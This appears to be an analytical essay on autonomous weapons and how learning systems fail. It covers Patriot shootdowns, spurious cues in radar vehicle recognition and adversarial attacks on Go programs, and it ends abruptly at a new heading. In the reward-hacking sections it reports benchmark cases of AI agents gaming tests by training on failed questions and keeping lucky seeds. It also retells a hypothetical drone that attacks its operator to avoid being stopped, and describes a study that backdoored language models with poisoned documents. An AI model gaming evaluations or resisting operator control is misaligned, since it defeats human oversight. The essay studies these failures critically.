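Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, counts anti-personnel mines among the autonomous weapons that have existed for decades, according to Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. If he is right, every position in this debate has to account for mines, which kill people but do not learn.

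Anti-personnel mines are a problem for people who want to restrict lethal robots to fixed, single-task programs. A mine has one task and one rule that anyone can understand, which is to explode under enough weight. States nevertheless agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, and the ICRC attributes the ban to their indiscriminate effects. Supporters of fixed programs can reply that a rule must be good as well as easy to understand, and that the mine's rule is bad because weight does not distinguish a soldier from a child. But if so, a fixed, narrow program is not enough to make a weapon acceptable.

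The responsibility argument has trouble with the mine for a different reason. Nobody can foresee who will step on the mine, yet most people would blame those who laid it beside a village. Sparrow's supporters could say that a mine makes no choice of its own, so the choice remains with the people who laid it. But it is hard to see why a drone makes more of a choice when it compares a detector's score with 0.5 than a mine does when it compares a weight with a minimum. If neither makes a choice, the people who send the drone are to blame in the same way, and the responsibility gap exists only for much more sophisticated machines.

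To be consistent, supporters of the dignity argument must condemn the mine, because it reduces a person to a weight. In The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, the leaders of the two organizations warn that the world is "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously. But their August appeal seems late if the mine is included, since by Gisel's count of existing weapons, machines have been killing people this way for decades.

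If a mine never detonated under a civilian, a wounded soldier or anyone trying to surrender, someone who judges weapons only by wrongful deaths would have to accept it. Someone who relies on the argument from dignity would still have to reject it, even if the army would otherwise shell the same field and kill some of the farmers who worked there.

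## Do machines learn things nobody meant to teach them?

The responsibility argument is strongest against weapons that do things their makers could not foresee. Machine learning can produce such weapons, because training changes a program's parameters in whatever way reduces its errors or raises its reward, even if the trainers did not intend the result. Unintended learning is when a machine picks up behaviour its makers did not want from this training. The cause may be a misleading cue in the training pictures, a reward that measures the wrong thing, a learned goal that suits only the training, or data distorted by an enemy. Researchers have measured misleading cues in images of real military vehicles, but most of what they know about the other causes comes from language models and games.

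### Misleading cues

Suppose the trainers photograph self-propelled guns only where the guns have been working, on ground their tracks have churned to mud, and photograph tractors only on clean roads. Their detector has the same form as the earlier one with two parameters, but its measurements are b, for how much an object looks as if it has a barrel, and m, for how muddy the ground is:

score = w_b b + w_m m

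The threshold is again 0.5. Netting half-hides the guns, so each gun has b = 0.5 and m = 1. Each tractor has 0 for both. The parameters start at 0, and each learning step changes a parameter in proportion to its measurement, so w_m grows twice as fast as w_b. The guns reach the correct score of 1 when w_b is 0.4 and w_m is 0.8.

The detector now gets every training picture right, and it would do as well on new pictures from the same places. But it gives a tractor in a muddy field a score of 0.8, so the drone attacks the tractor. It gives a gun on a clean road 0.2, so the drone flies past. The detector learned to treat mud as a sign of a gun, which nobody meant to teach it, because the trainers never showed it a picture of mud without a gun.

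Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much a real network can learn from the ground alone. The images came from MSTAR, a set of radar pictures that American military researchers released in the late 1990s. It covers ten vehicles, including tanks, a bulldozer and the 2S1, a Soviet self-propelled gun. After training on 3,671 images, the network correctly named the vehicle in 99.1% of 3,203 others. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every training and test image, leaving only a strip of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge. A network trained on these strips still named the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

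This does not prove that the first network ignored the vehicles. A network that received only the middle of each image scored 98.5%, so the vehicle was also enough for a high score. Nobody can tell from a score of 99% whether a network is using the vehicle or the rest of the image.

The difference shows when the location changes. Shaya repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, training on images from two simple landscapes and testing on images from a factory area, a city and woodland. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

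| What the network received | Accuracy in the training places | Accuracy in new places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and the ground close to it | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new places the network did better without most of the ground, so what it had learned about the ground lowered its accuracy there. That accounts for only 8 points of the fall in accuracy, which was still 64 points when the network received little except the vehicle. Some of the remaining fall may come from the ground too, because the square that Shaya left visible was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle fit in a box 45 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of the "vehicle" image was not vehicle. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, though he trained each network three times and the results barely varied.

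Researchers have known about the problem in MSTAR for two decades. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by using ground that appeared in both the training and test images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traced part of the problem to the contrast between vehicle and ground, which was similar for all the vehicles. Randomly varying that contrast made networks rely less on the ground, but large networks still learned the ground's texture.

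### The network that learned the weather

Textbooks usually illustrate misleading cues with a story about tanks. In the story, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it works perfectly at first but fails on new photographs. The researchers then notice that they took all the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

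The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the tank story and finds no original source for any of them. In some versions, the photos of tanks were taken in sunny weather and the photos of empty woods in cloudy weather. In others, the network tells American tanks from Soviet ones, or it picks up on the time of day or a difference in how a laboratory developed two rolls of film. In one version, the failure happens in the 1991 Gulf War, when unmanned tanks shoot at everything in hazy weather. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spread the story in the early 1990s, and citations tend to lead back to him and no further.

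Two facts do have a source. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in an email that, at a talk some fifty years earlier, he had suggested that a network trained to find tanks was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. The essay speculates that later retellings presented his suggestion as an actual finding. If the talk was about Kanal's system, Fredkin was probably wrong, because its designers already used a processing step that removes overall brightness.

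The essay concludes that this kind of bias is real but that the legend exaggerates it, and that people should cite real cases. For weapons, the MSTAR results are a better case than the legend, because networks that use the ground as well as the vehicle can pass repeated tests as long as the test images come from the same field. A network that had learned only the weather would fail the first test that controlled for weather.

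### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the most. If the reward doesn't match what the makers want, the machine may find a way to raise it without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) describe a hypothetical weapon that must reduce the enemy's presence and whose success is measured by how little gunfire it detects. It attacks building sites and firework displays because they are loud too. The paper offers no data from real weapons.

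A bad measure can also mislead people who train a detector without using rewards. Suppose one vehicle in 200 is a gun, and the trainers keep the version of the detector with the highest accuracy. They will keep one that never reports a gun, because it is correct for 99.5% of vehicles. A version that finds 95% of the guns and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles is correct for only 99.0%.

Most recent measurements of reward hacking come from language models working as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of agents that were training other models to do well on a test. It found 36 cases of rule-breaking across six agent models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 broke rules most often, an average of 1.6 and 0.8 times per run. In 22 of their 24 cases, the agent ran the test, read which questions the trained model had failed,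 wrote training examples for those questions, and ran the test again. The score went up, but it no longer measured how the model would do on new questions. OpenAI's GPT models broke rules less often. In three of their four cases, the agent repeated the same training with different random starting numbers and kept the luckiest result.

Some models cheat far more often than others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) compared successive releases on five sets of tasks and found that violations generally became more common until GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. Some of the earlier rise may reflect opportunity, because the researchers did not ensure that every model had the same access to the network and the code's history.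 *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 games and found that a model's tendency to exploit them in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another, so a good record on one kind of task is weak evidence about other kinds.

### The drone that turned on its operator

The best-known story of reward hacking by a weapon is about a test that the US Air Force says it never ran. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, he described a simulated drone that had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator giving the final order. In his account, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so when the operator said no, the drone attacked the operator. After it was trained not to do so, it destroyed the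 tower that the operator used to communicate with it.

News outlets reported this as a real simulation. In a notice added to its website on 2 June 2023, the Society stated that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military (reproduced in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*). Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* (2023) quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denying that the service had run any such simulation.

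The reasoning in the thought experiment is sound, given its premises. Suppose the drone gets 1 point for each site it destroys, finds ten sites, and is ordered to leave four of them alone. It earns 6 points if it obeys, but 10 if the operator is dead or out of contact and it can attack anyway. A large penalty for killing the operator would still leave the drone with a reason to destroy the tower. A better fix is to give it 1 point for each order to hold fire that it obeys, so that obedience also earns 10 points. But if the trainers gave 2 points to be safe, the drone would score highest by seeking out targets that its operator was likely to forbid.

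But this scenario is possible only if the drone could attack its operator during training and did so often enough to learn that attacking raised its score. The detector in the example drone could not learn this, because it only scores pictures.

### Goals that come apart

A machine can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called goal misgeneralization. This happens when two goals lead to the same actions throughout training. The machine learns one, but its makers assume it has learned the other until it encounters a situation where the two lead to different actions. The machine still acts competently in that situation, but it pursues a goal its makers did not intend.

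Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that a program can learn a goal nobody meant to teach it, using a simple video game called CoinRun. They rewarded the program for reaching a coin, which in training always lay at the far right end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end, still able to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies. The reward was correct, but in training, running to the end had earned exactly as much of it as going to the coin. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of training levels reduced the problem.

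Something similar could happen to the software that steers the example drone. Suppose its developers train it in a simulator where every fresh set of tracks ends at a self-propelled gun, and reward it for finding guns. The rules "find the gun" and "follow the tracks to the end" earn the same reward in all 10,000 simulated flights, so training cannot favour the first rule. Over real farmland, perhaps one fresh set of tracks in 20 leads to a gun, and the rest lead to tractors.

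The result depends on how the developers divide the work. If a separate detector must recognise a gun before the drone attacks, following tractors mostly wastes time. If one learned program both searches and attacks, and it treats the end of a track as its target, it will attack a tractor 19 times out of 20. Colijn and Podar describe a military scenario in which a surveillance drone assigned to track enemy movements starts following aid convoys. That scenario is also invented, and nobody has publicly documented goal misgeneralization in a weapon.

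### Gaak

In 2002, Noel Sharkey, who later campaigned against autonomous weapons, directed an exhibition of "living robots" at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, England. *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (Higgens, 2002), published in the Independent, reported that staff had taken a small robot called Gaak out of the arena and put it in a makeshift paddock. Sharkey left it unwatched for 15 minutes. Gaak forced its way out, travelled down an access slope and through the front door, and reached the entrance to the car park, where a visitor nearly ran it over.

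A 2016 article on OxPol, the blog of Oxford University's politics department, says Gaak crossed the car park "to the M1 motorway", a detail that does not appear in the report from the time. The article concludes that learning machines are unpredictable and argues that nobody can adequately test a weapon that keeps changing.

Gaak's escape probably does not support that lesson. *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it* (North, 2002) described the plan before the exhibition opened. Some robots would hunt and others would flee, and numbers called "genes" would set when, where and how fast each one moved. Staff would periodically remove the two robots with the most energy, copy half the genes of each into another robot, and use it to replace the weakest. If the exhibition followed this plan, the robots changed when staff reprogrammed them, and Gaak's program stayed the same during the 15 minutes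 in which it escaped. In a weapon, this would be retraining between missions rather than learning in the field.

It is also unclear whether learning had anything to do with the escape. Sharkey told the Independent that all the robots had learned a significant amount since March and that Gaak's ability to find its way out surprised everyone. But he did not see it happen, and nobody reported testing whether a robot with its original genes would also escape from the same paddock. A robot with a fixed program that drives forward and turns when it bumps into something will also leave a weak enclosure eventually. Either way, the staff had selected robots for gathering energy inside a walled arena, where staying within bounds took no ability, so they had no reason to expect a robot to stay put anywhere else.

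### Data an enemy has distorted

In the cases so far, the trainers or designers made the mistake. An enemy can also cause one on purpose by influencing the data a weapon learns from. An army that retrains its detectors on footage from the front depends on pictures of vehicles that the enemy has painted, covered and parked. The enemy might also tamper with the stored files or their labels.

A large archive may offer less protection against corrupted examples than it seems to. In a 2025 study, Souly and colleagues added 250 corrupted documents to the training data of language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This gave all the models a hidden but harmless fault that made them produce gibberish when they met a particular phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much genuine text as the smallest. The result may not apply to a vehicle detector,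 but it is a reason not to assume that a few bad examples will have no effect among millions of good ones.

People can at least inspect an archive. They can ask where a film came from, compare it with others, and remove it and train again. A drone that learns over the search box has three or four objects to learn from and nobody to ask. The article on OxPol warned in 2016 that a weapon in constant need of new sensor data would be open to this kind of deception. (An enemy can fool a frozen detector too, but that leaves its parameters unchanged, and the next flight starts afresh.)

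### One target in 200 vehicles

Small changes in a detector can have large effects when targets are rare. Suppose that 1 vehicle in 200 in the search box is a self-propelled gun, that the detector finds 95% of the guns, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. Among 20,000 vehicles there would be 100 guns, of which it flags 95, and 19,900 other vehicles, of which it flags 199. Real guns therefore make up 95 of 294 flagged vehicles, or about 32%. In general, if p is the proportion of vehicles that are targets, d the rate of detection and f the rate of false alarms, then

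share of flagged vehicles that are targets = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the drone learns in the field and one of the processes described above raises its false alarm rate from 1% to 3%. The detector still finds 95 guns, but it also flags 597 other vehicles, so only about 14% of the 692 vehicles it flags are guns. If each drone attacks the first vehicle it flags, 100 drones would hit an average of 68 wrong vehicles before the change and 86 after it.

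If the same learning raised detection from 95% to 100%, guns would still make up only about 14% of the flagged vehicles, because false alarms among the other 199 vehicles would outnumber the one gun. For half the flagged vehicles to be guns, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.5%. Even the detector that has not drifted is a poor basis for attacking without a person's approval, at least in a place with so much civilian traffic.

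The drift would be hard to notice from a single flight. Over 100 vehicles, the detector would average one false alarm before the drift and three after, but a detector with an unchanged rate of 1% would still produce three or more in about 8% of such flights. The drone also could not count its own false alarms, because it would not raise an alarm it could identify as false.

### What freezing prevents

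Freezing the parameters before a mission prevents new wrong lessons, including the drift from 1% to 3% in the calculation. It also prevents "bursting", a fault that can occur without an enemy or misleading pictures. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reports that engineers encountered bursting in the 1970s and 1980s, when they began to use controllers that adjust themselves. Such a controller would work for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then settle down again.

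The example drone could continually estimate how many degrees a second it turns for each degree of rudder. Suppose the true figure is 2. While the drone flies straight, the rudder hardly moves, so estimates of 2 and 0.5 both fit its measurements, and the estimate can drift from 2 to 0.5. If the drone then has to turn at 10 degrees a second, it applies 20 degrees of rudder instead of 5 and turns four times as fast as intended. The swinging provides the measurements needed to correct the estimate, and the flight becomes steady again. Bursting shows that constant measurements are not enough if they don't vary, even in flight control, which seemed the safest place to allow learning because a drone can always measure whether it is level.

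Freezing a model does not remove the wrong lessons it has already learned. Shaya's networks had stopped learning when he tested them in new places, but what they had learned about the ground still misled them. The language models in the cheating benchmarks also normally have locked parameters, and they still find loopholes. Faults caused by corrupted training data remain in the frozen model as well. If a frozen detector has learned to look for mud, a week of rain can triple its rate of false alarms without any change in the software, and the result is the same as in the calculation.

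Retraining between missions could remove a wrong lesson or add one. Shaya found an example of a wrong lesson being added when he varied the angle from which the radar looked down at the vehicles. When the network had no training images of any vehicle type from within 45 degrees of the test angle, it recognised 22.4% of the vehicles. When he added images from the test angle for all but a few types, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned most of their images to types it had seen from that angle. An army might well do the same by accident if it collects pictures of enemy guns from a new height but none of tractors. If its detector behaves like Shaya's network, the update could make the drone more likely to mistake a tractor for a gun.

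### What a narrow task changes

A narrow task leaves less room for reward hacking and for learning a goal other than the intended one, because both require a machine that can choose between different ways of acting. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, whether agents cheated at all depended more on the task than on the model. The benchmark's checks flagged most runs in which agents trained models for BFCL, a test of using software functions, but no agent cheated when training models for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A detector that turns a picture into a number leaves hardly any room for this kind of cheating. An army that fine-tunes a general-purpose model for the same job benefits less, because bad behavior learned in one subject can spread to others, which is called emergent misalignment.

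A machine restricted to one task can still be misled by irrelevant cues and distorted data. Naming ten vehicles from radar images is a very narrow task, yet a network trained to do it got 73% of them right from the ground alone. The essay on the tank legend argues that networks trained on millions of varied images are less likely to depend on such cues, which is reasonable. But Shaya also tested SARATR-X, which had already learned from about 180,000 radar images of many kinds. It matched the other network's 99.1% on whole images and identified even more vehicles from the ground alone, 79.2% against 73.3%. This is one model with one training method, so it does not refute the argument, but it does show that larger and more varied training data does not guarantee that a network will ignore misleading cues.

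Limiting a detector to a single kind of target helps trainers correct a misleading cue more than it helps them avoid one. They can list what might appear with the target and photograph the missing combinations, which in the example are tractors in mud and guns on clean roads. With those pictures added, the only parameters that score every object correctly are 2 for the barrel and 0 for the mud, and the detector no longer attacks the tractor. But ten possible cues, each present or absent, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for every kind of vehicle, and trainers can include only the cues they have thought of.

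## Does a fixed program make a weapon predictable?

A weapon can be predictable in two senses. Technical predictability is how consistently it does the same thing under the same conditions. Operational predictability is how well its user can foresee what it will do in a real place with a real enemy. A frozen detector that has learned to treat mud as a sign of a gun will give the same picture of a muddy tractor the same score every time, so its testers could call it predictable. But an attack on the tractor would surprise the commander who sent the drone.

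Fixing a program mainly improves technical predictability. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) asks how predictable an AI weapon should be "in any given instance of use". The answer has to account for the place and the enemy as well as the software. The heads of the UN and the ICRC want a ban on unpredictable weapons, which would also have to account for all three.

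### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks flying objects, and its computer sorts them into types by written criteria. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members.

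The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

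The program had applied its criteria as written, but the Board found that several things had contributed to the accident.

| Contributing factor | What the Board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and should have been tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq |
| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
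| Rules of engagement | They did not stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified |
| Communications | The battery's own equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace |
| IFF codes | The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of codes in use |
| The Tornado's transponder | It had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not show |
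| Routes and instructions | The return route did not allow for Patriot's likely arcs of fire, and the guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

The broad criteria alone were not enough to destroy the Tornado. A reply from its transponder would have prevented the engagement, and if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Board says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley's US Army Research Laboratory report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), says they had less than ten seconds, perhaps counting from a later moment. The American inquiry attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

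People chose to fire, so the battery did not act as an autonomous weapon under the definition agreed in Geneva. But a crew that had learned to trust the computer was unlikely to catch its mistake.

The second shootdown came closer to full autonomy. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before any shot, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error specialists later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The interceptor shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

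This is Hawley's account, and it goes further than the official one. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that US Central Command's published summary does not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. If Hawley is right, the automatic mode worked just as it had before the Tornado was lost. Commanders had changed the procedure around it to improve safety, and the officer either did not know or did not remember what his order would do under the new procedure. People can make a fixed program harder to predict by changing how they use it.

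The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But the Board thought largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, not a war with nine missiles and about 41,000 allied flights. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

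Two losses in 41,000 flights is a rate of about one in 20,500. By the 3/n rule used earlier for the detector, testers would need about 61,500 flights without a mistake to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower. Yet two of the 11 targets (18%) that American Patriot units engaged were friendly aircraft.

### A clock that ran slow

Patriot's fixed logic had also failed in the 1991 Gulf War, when a Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 25 February and killed 28 soldiers. A 1992 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to Patriot's software (quoted in The Register, 2004).

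The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the program used a number that was slightly too small and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each count. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, so its clock was wrong by

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

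A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The radar searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky, and the battery never fired.

The Patriot's program did not learn, and any Patriot that had run for 100 hours would have made the same error. But the error depended on how long the system had been running, which the crew had no reason to think mattered. The designers had expected Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. Restarting it would have fixed the problem temporarily. The Army had warned users that very long running times could cause trouble, but did not say how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

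### When the place changes

A frozen model can surprise its user for a similar reason. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Suppose a detector meets several conditions, such as dry ground and mud. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the share of objects it meets in each condition, and e₁, e₂ and so on its error rate in each. Its overall error rate is

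q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + …

Freezing a detector's parameters fixes its error rate in each condition, but the weather, the season and the enemy can all change how common each condition is. Suppose the detector is wrong about 1% of vehicles on dry ground and 20% of vehicles in mud. If testers use 95% of vehicles on dry ground and the rest in mud, they measure an error rate of just under 2%. After a week of rain, with 90% of vehicles in mud, the rate is about 18%. If nobody tested the detector on snow, the commander doesn't know its error rate there.

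In Shaya's radar experiments, described earlier, a network's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8% in new landscapes. The result was nearly the same each time he trained the network, but a user who had seen only the 96.8% figure would have had no warning of the drop.

Militaries are not well equipped to make such forecasts. Kuntz (2025) writes that the US Defense Department lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that biased or poor data can lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes, including violations of international law.

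People can also use a hand-written program in conditions it does not suit. One of Patriot's engineers told Hawley that the rules for its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there is far more traffic and objects are harder to tell apart. Hawley calls its rules "brittle" there, meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using the automatic mode.

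In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the danger, which he could foresee because he knew roughly how the automatic mode worked and where the Army meant to use it. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. Nobody could have used the same reasoning to predict that Shaya's network would fail in woodland. Being able to foresee failures this way is an advantage of written rules, but the Army did not benefit because it did not act on the warning.

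### Who can predict the weapon?

SIPRI quotes a definition under which an automated system is predictable if its rules are known, but the definition does not specify who must know them. Operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the crews' training and procedures did not include this information, and the crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

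The Tornado's crew had even less information. They followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base and set their IFF switches correctly, but nothing in the cockpit showed that the transponder wasn't transmitting. A farmer under the example drone likewise has no way of finding out that it attacks long tubes with hot engines.

A user can foresee what a program will do without understanding how it works. A crew can learn from practice which objects a machine tends to confuse, if the software stays the same in battle and the practice includes cases the machine gets wrong. Freezing the software helps with the first condition, but Patriot crews mostly rehearsed routines, so years of training on a fixed program did not show them where it failed.

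The enemy can learn about a weapon too. One of the five written conditions for the example drone was that a target must be at least 200 metres from any building on the stored map. An enemy who reads that condition can protect a gun from the drone by parking it 190 metres from a mapped barn. Written rules are easier for reviewers to check because they are readable, but an enemy who captures a copy can read them too. Finding the weak points of a frozen neural network takes more work, but researchers have done it with networks that play the board game Go.

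### Beating a frozen Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They kept KataGo's parameters fixed and trained a second program, the attacker, by having it play KataGo repeatedly. The attacker could run a copy of KataGo to compute its response to any position, but had no access to its parameters. During games, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

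The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search (choosing its moves without looking ahead). Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

The researchers then added a written rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The rule stopped the trick, and KataGo played about as well as before. But when they trained a new attacker against the protected version, the attacker found a different weakness, luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

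KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with this trap to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well that worked. The table's second column gives the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the passing rule | No search | 100% |
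| Original, with the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |
| Retrained, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retrained further, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

With 4,096 visits, the original KataGo was much stronger than the best human players, while the attackers lost to amateurs. They beat KataGo only because they had found situations that it handled badly. A program whose parameters never change will handle those situations badly in the next game too.

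The retrained versions defended well against the attacker that had prompted the retraining, but lost to newer attackers trained against them. The last two win rates come from different attackers and different amounts of search, so they do not show that KataGo got worse between 2023 and 2024.

These results suggest that a frozen weapon shouldn't be trusted just because it performs well on average. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which researchers searched for the disturbances most likely to make a trained program fail, and found failures that random disturbances would hardly ever have caused. An enemy looking for a detector's weaknesses would search in a similar way, whereas testing the detector on a thousand ordinary pictures is more like trying random disturbances.

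Attacking a drone is harder in some ways than attacking a Go program. An attacking Go program can play as many practice games as its makers can pay for, but an enemy needs a working copy of the drone's detector to practise on and must then use paint and netting to reproduce whatever fools it. Getting the copy may be the easier part, judging by the unencrypted Russian drone from Zaporizhzhia.

The experiments also don't show that a weapon should learn in the field, because nobody tested a version of KataGo that learned during a match. The defence that did use learning resembles retraining a weapon between missions. It stopped the known attack but left the program open to new ones. An army that retrains its weapons this way can expect to keep doing so for as long as the enemy keeps looking for new attacks.

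### A fleet of copies

Machines with the same software not only tend to fall for the same tricks but are also poor checks on one another.

Before the F/A-18 was shot down, two Patriot batteries both reported it as an Iraqi missile. The command centre recorded its path as a missile track too, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. Matching reports are good evidence if they are independent, but two batteries with the same software can make the same mistake for the same reason. If each is wrong with probability p, the probability that both are wrong at once is

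p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ, the correlation, is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. With p at 1%, independent batteries would both be wrong once in 10,000 times. With a correlation of 0.8, it would happen about once in 125 times. In the first case, waiting for a second battery to agree would remove 99% of the false alarms, and in the second it would remove only about a fifth.

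Nobody has published the figures needed to estimate the real correlation. Shared software may not have been the cause, because interference could have caused errors in two radars even if different companies had programmed them.

Machines that learn separately have the opposite problem. Imagine 100 reusable drones that start with the same detector and a false alarm rate of 1%. Each learns from the fields it flies over. After a month, 90 of them have improved to 0.5% and the other ten have worsened to 10%. The fleet's average is 1.45%, though no drone has that rate. A lieutenant about to launch one does not know which kind he has. Checking that every drone's rate is below 1% would take 30,000 trials, compared with 300 for one frozen version.

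Letting each drone learn separately might give only weak protection against a decoy that could fool them all. In the Go experiments, Wang and colleagues found that human experts could use the attacker's strategy to beat several top programs, even though different teams had trained them.

Feldman and colleagues recommend using several different models, which would give some variety without learning in the field. An army could freeze five detectors, test each one 300 times (1,500 trials in all) and mix them in the fleet. The lieutenant would then know which version he had and how it had performed in testing.

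### What fixing a program secures

When a weapon with a fixed program kills the wrong person, investigators can reproduce the mistake by running the program again on the same inputs. In the Tornado inquiry, the Board had the aircraft's data recorder and knew the classification criteria, so it could establish that the flight profile met them. Investigators could also rerun a frozen detector on the same images, although they would struggle to identify which parameters caused the error.

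If the weapon was learning, they would also need its parameters from the moment it fired. A drone whose detector had 10 million parameters, at one byte each, could save a copy every minute for half an hour using only 300 megabytes. But the warhead would destroy the copies along with the drone, and an enemy jamming its radio would prevent it from transmitting them first. A reusable weapon, such as a ship's gun, could keep these copies much more easily.

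What an army learns about one copy of a fixed program also applies to every other copy, and keeps applying, as long as the army uses them in the same way and in similar conditions. Commanders can therefore respond to a fault in one unit by restricting all of them. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the US Air Force withdrew every Patriot unit's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence, and Patriot did not fire again in that war. If each battery had been learning by itself, commanders could have inferred much less about the others from two bad shootdowns.

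A fault can remain even after it has been traced. The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that it had changed Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. Hawley reported in 2007 that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in a later operational test of revised software. The crews in that test had not met their training objectives, so the software may not have been the only cause.

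## Can a weapon that changes be tested?

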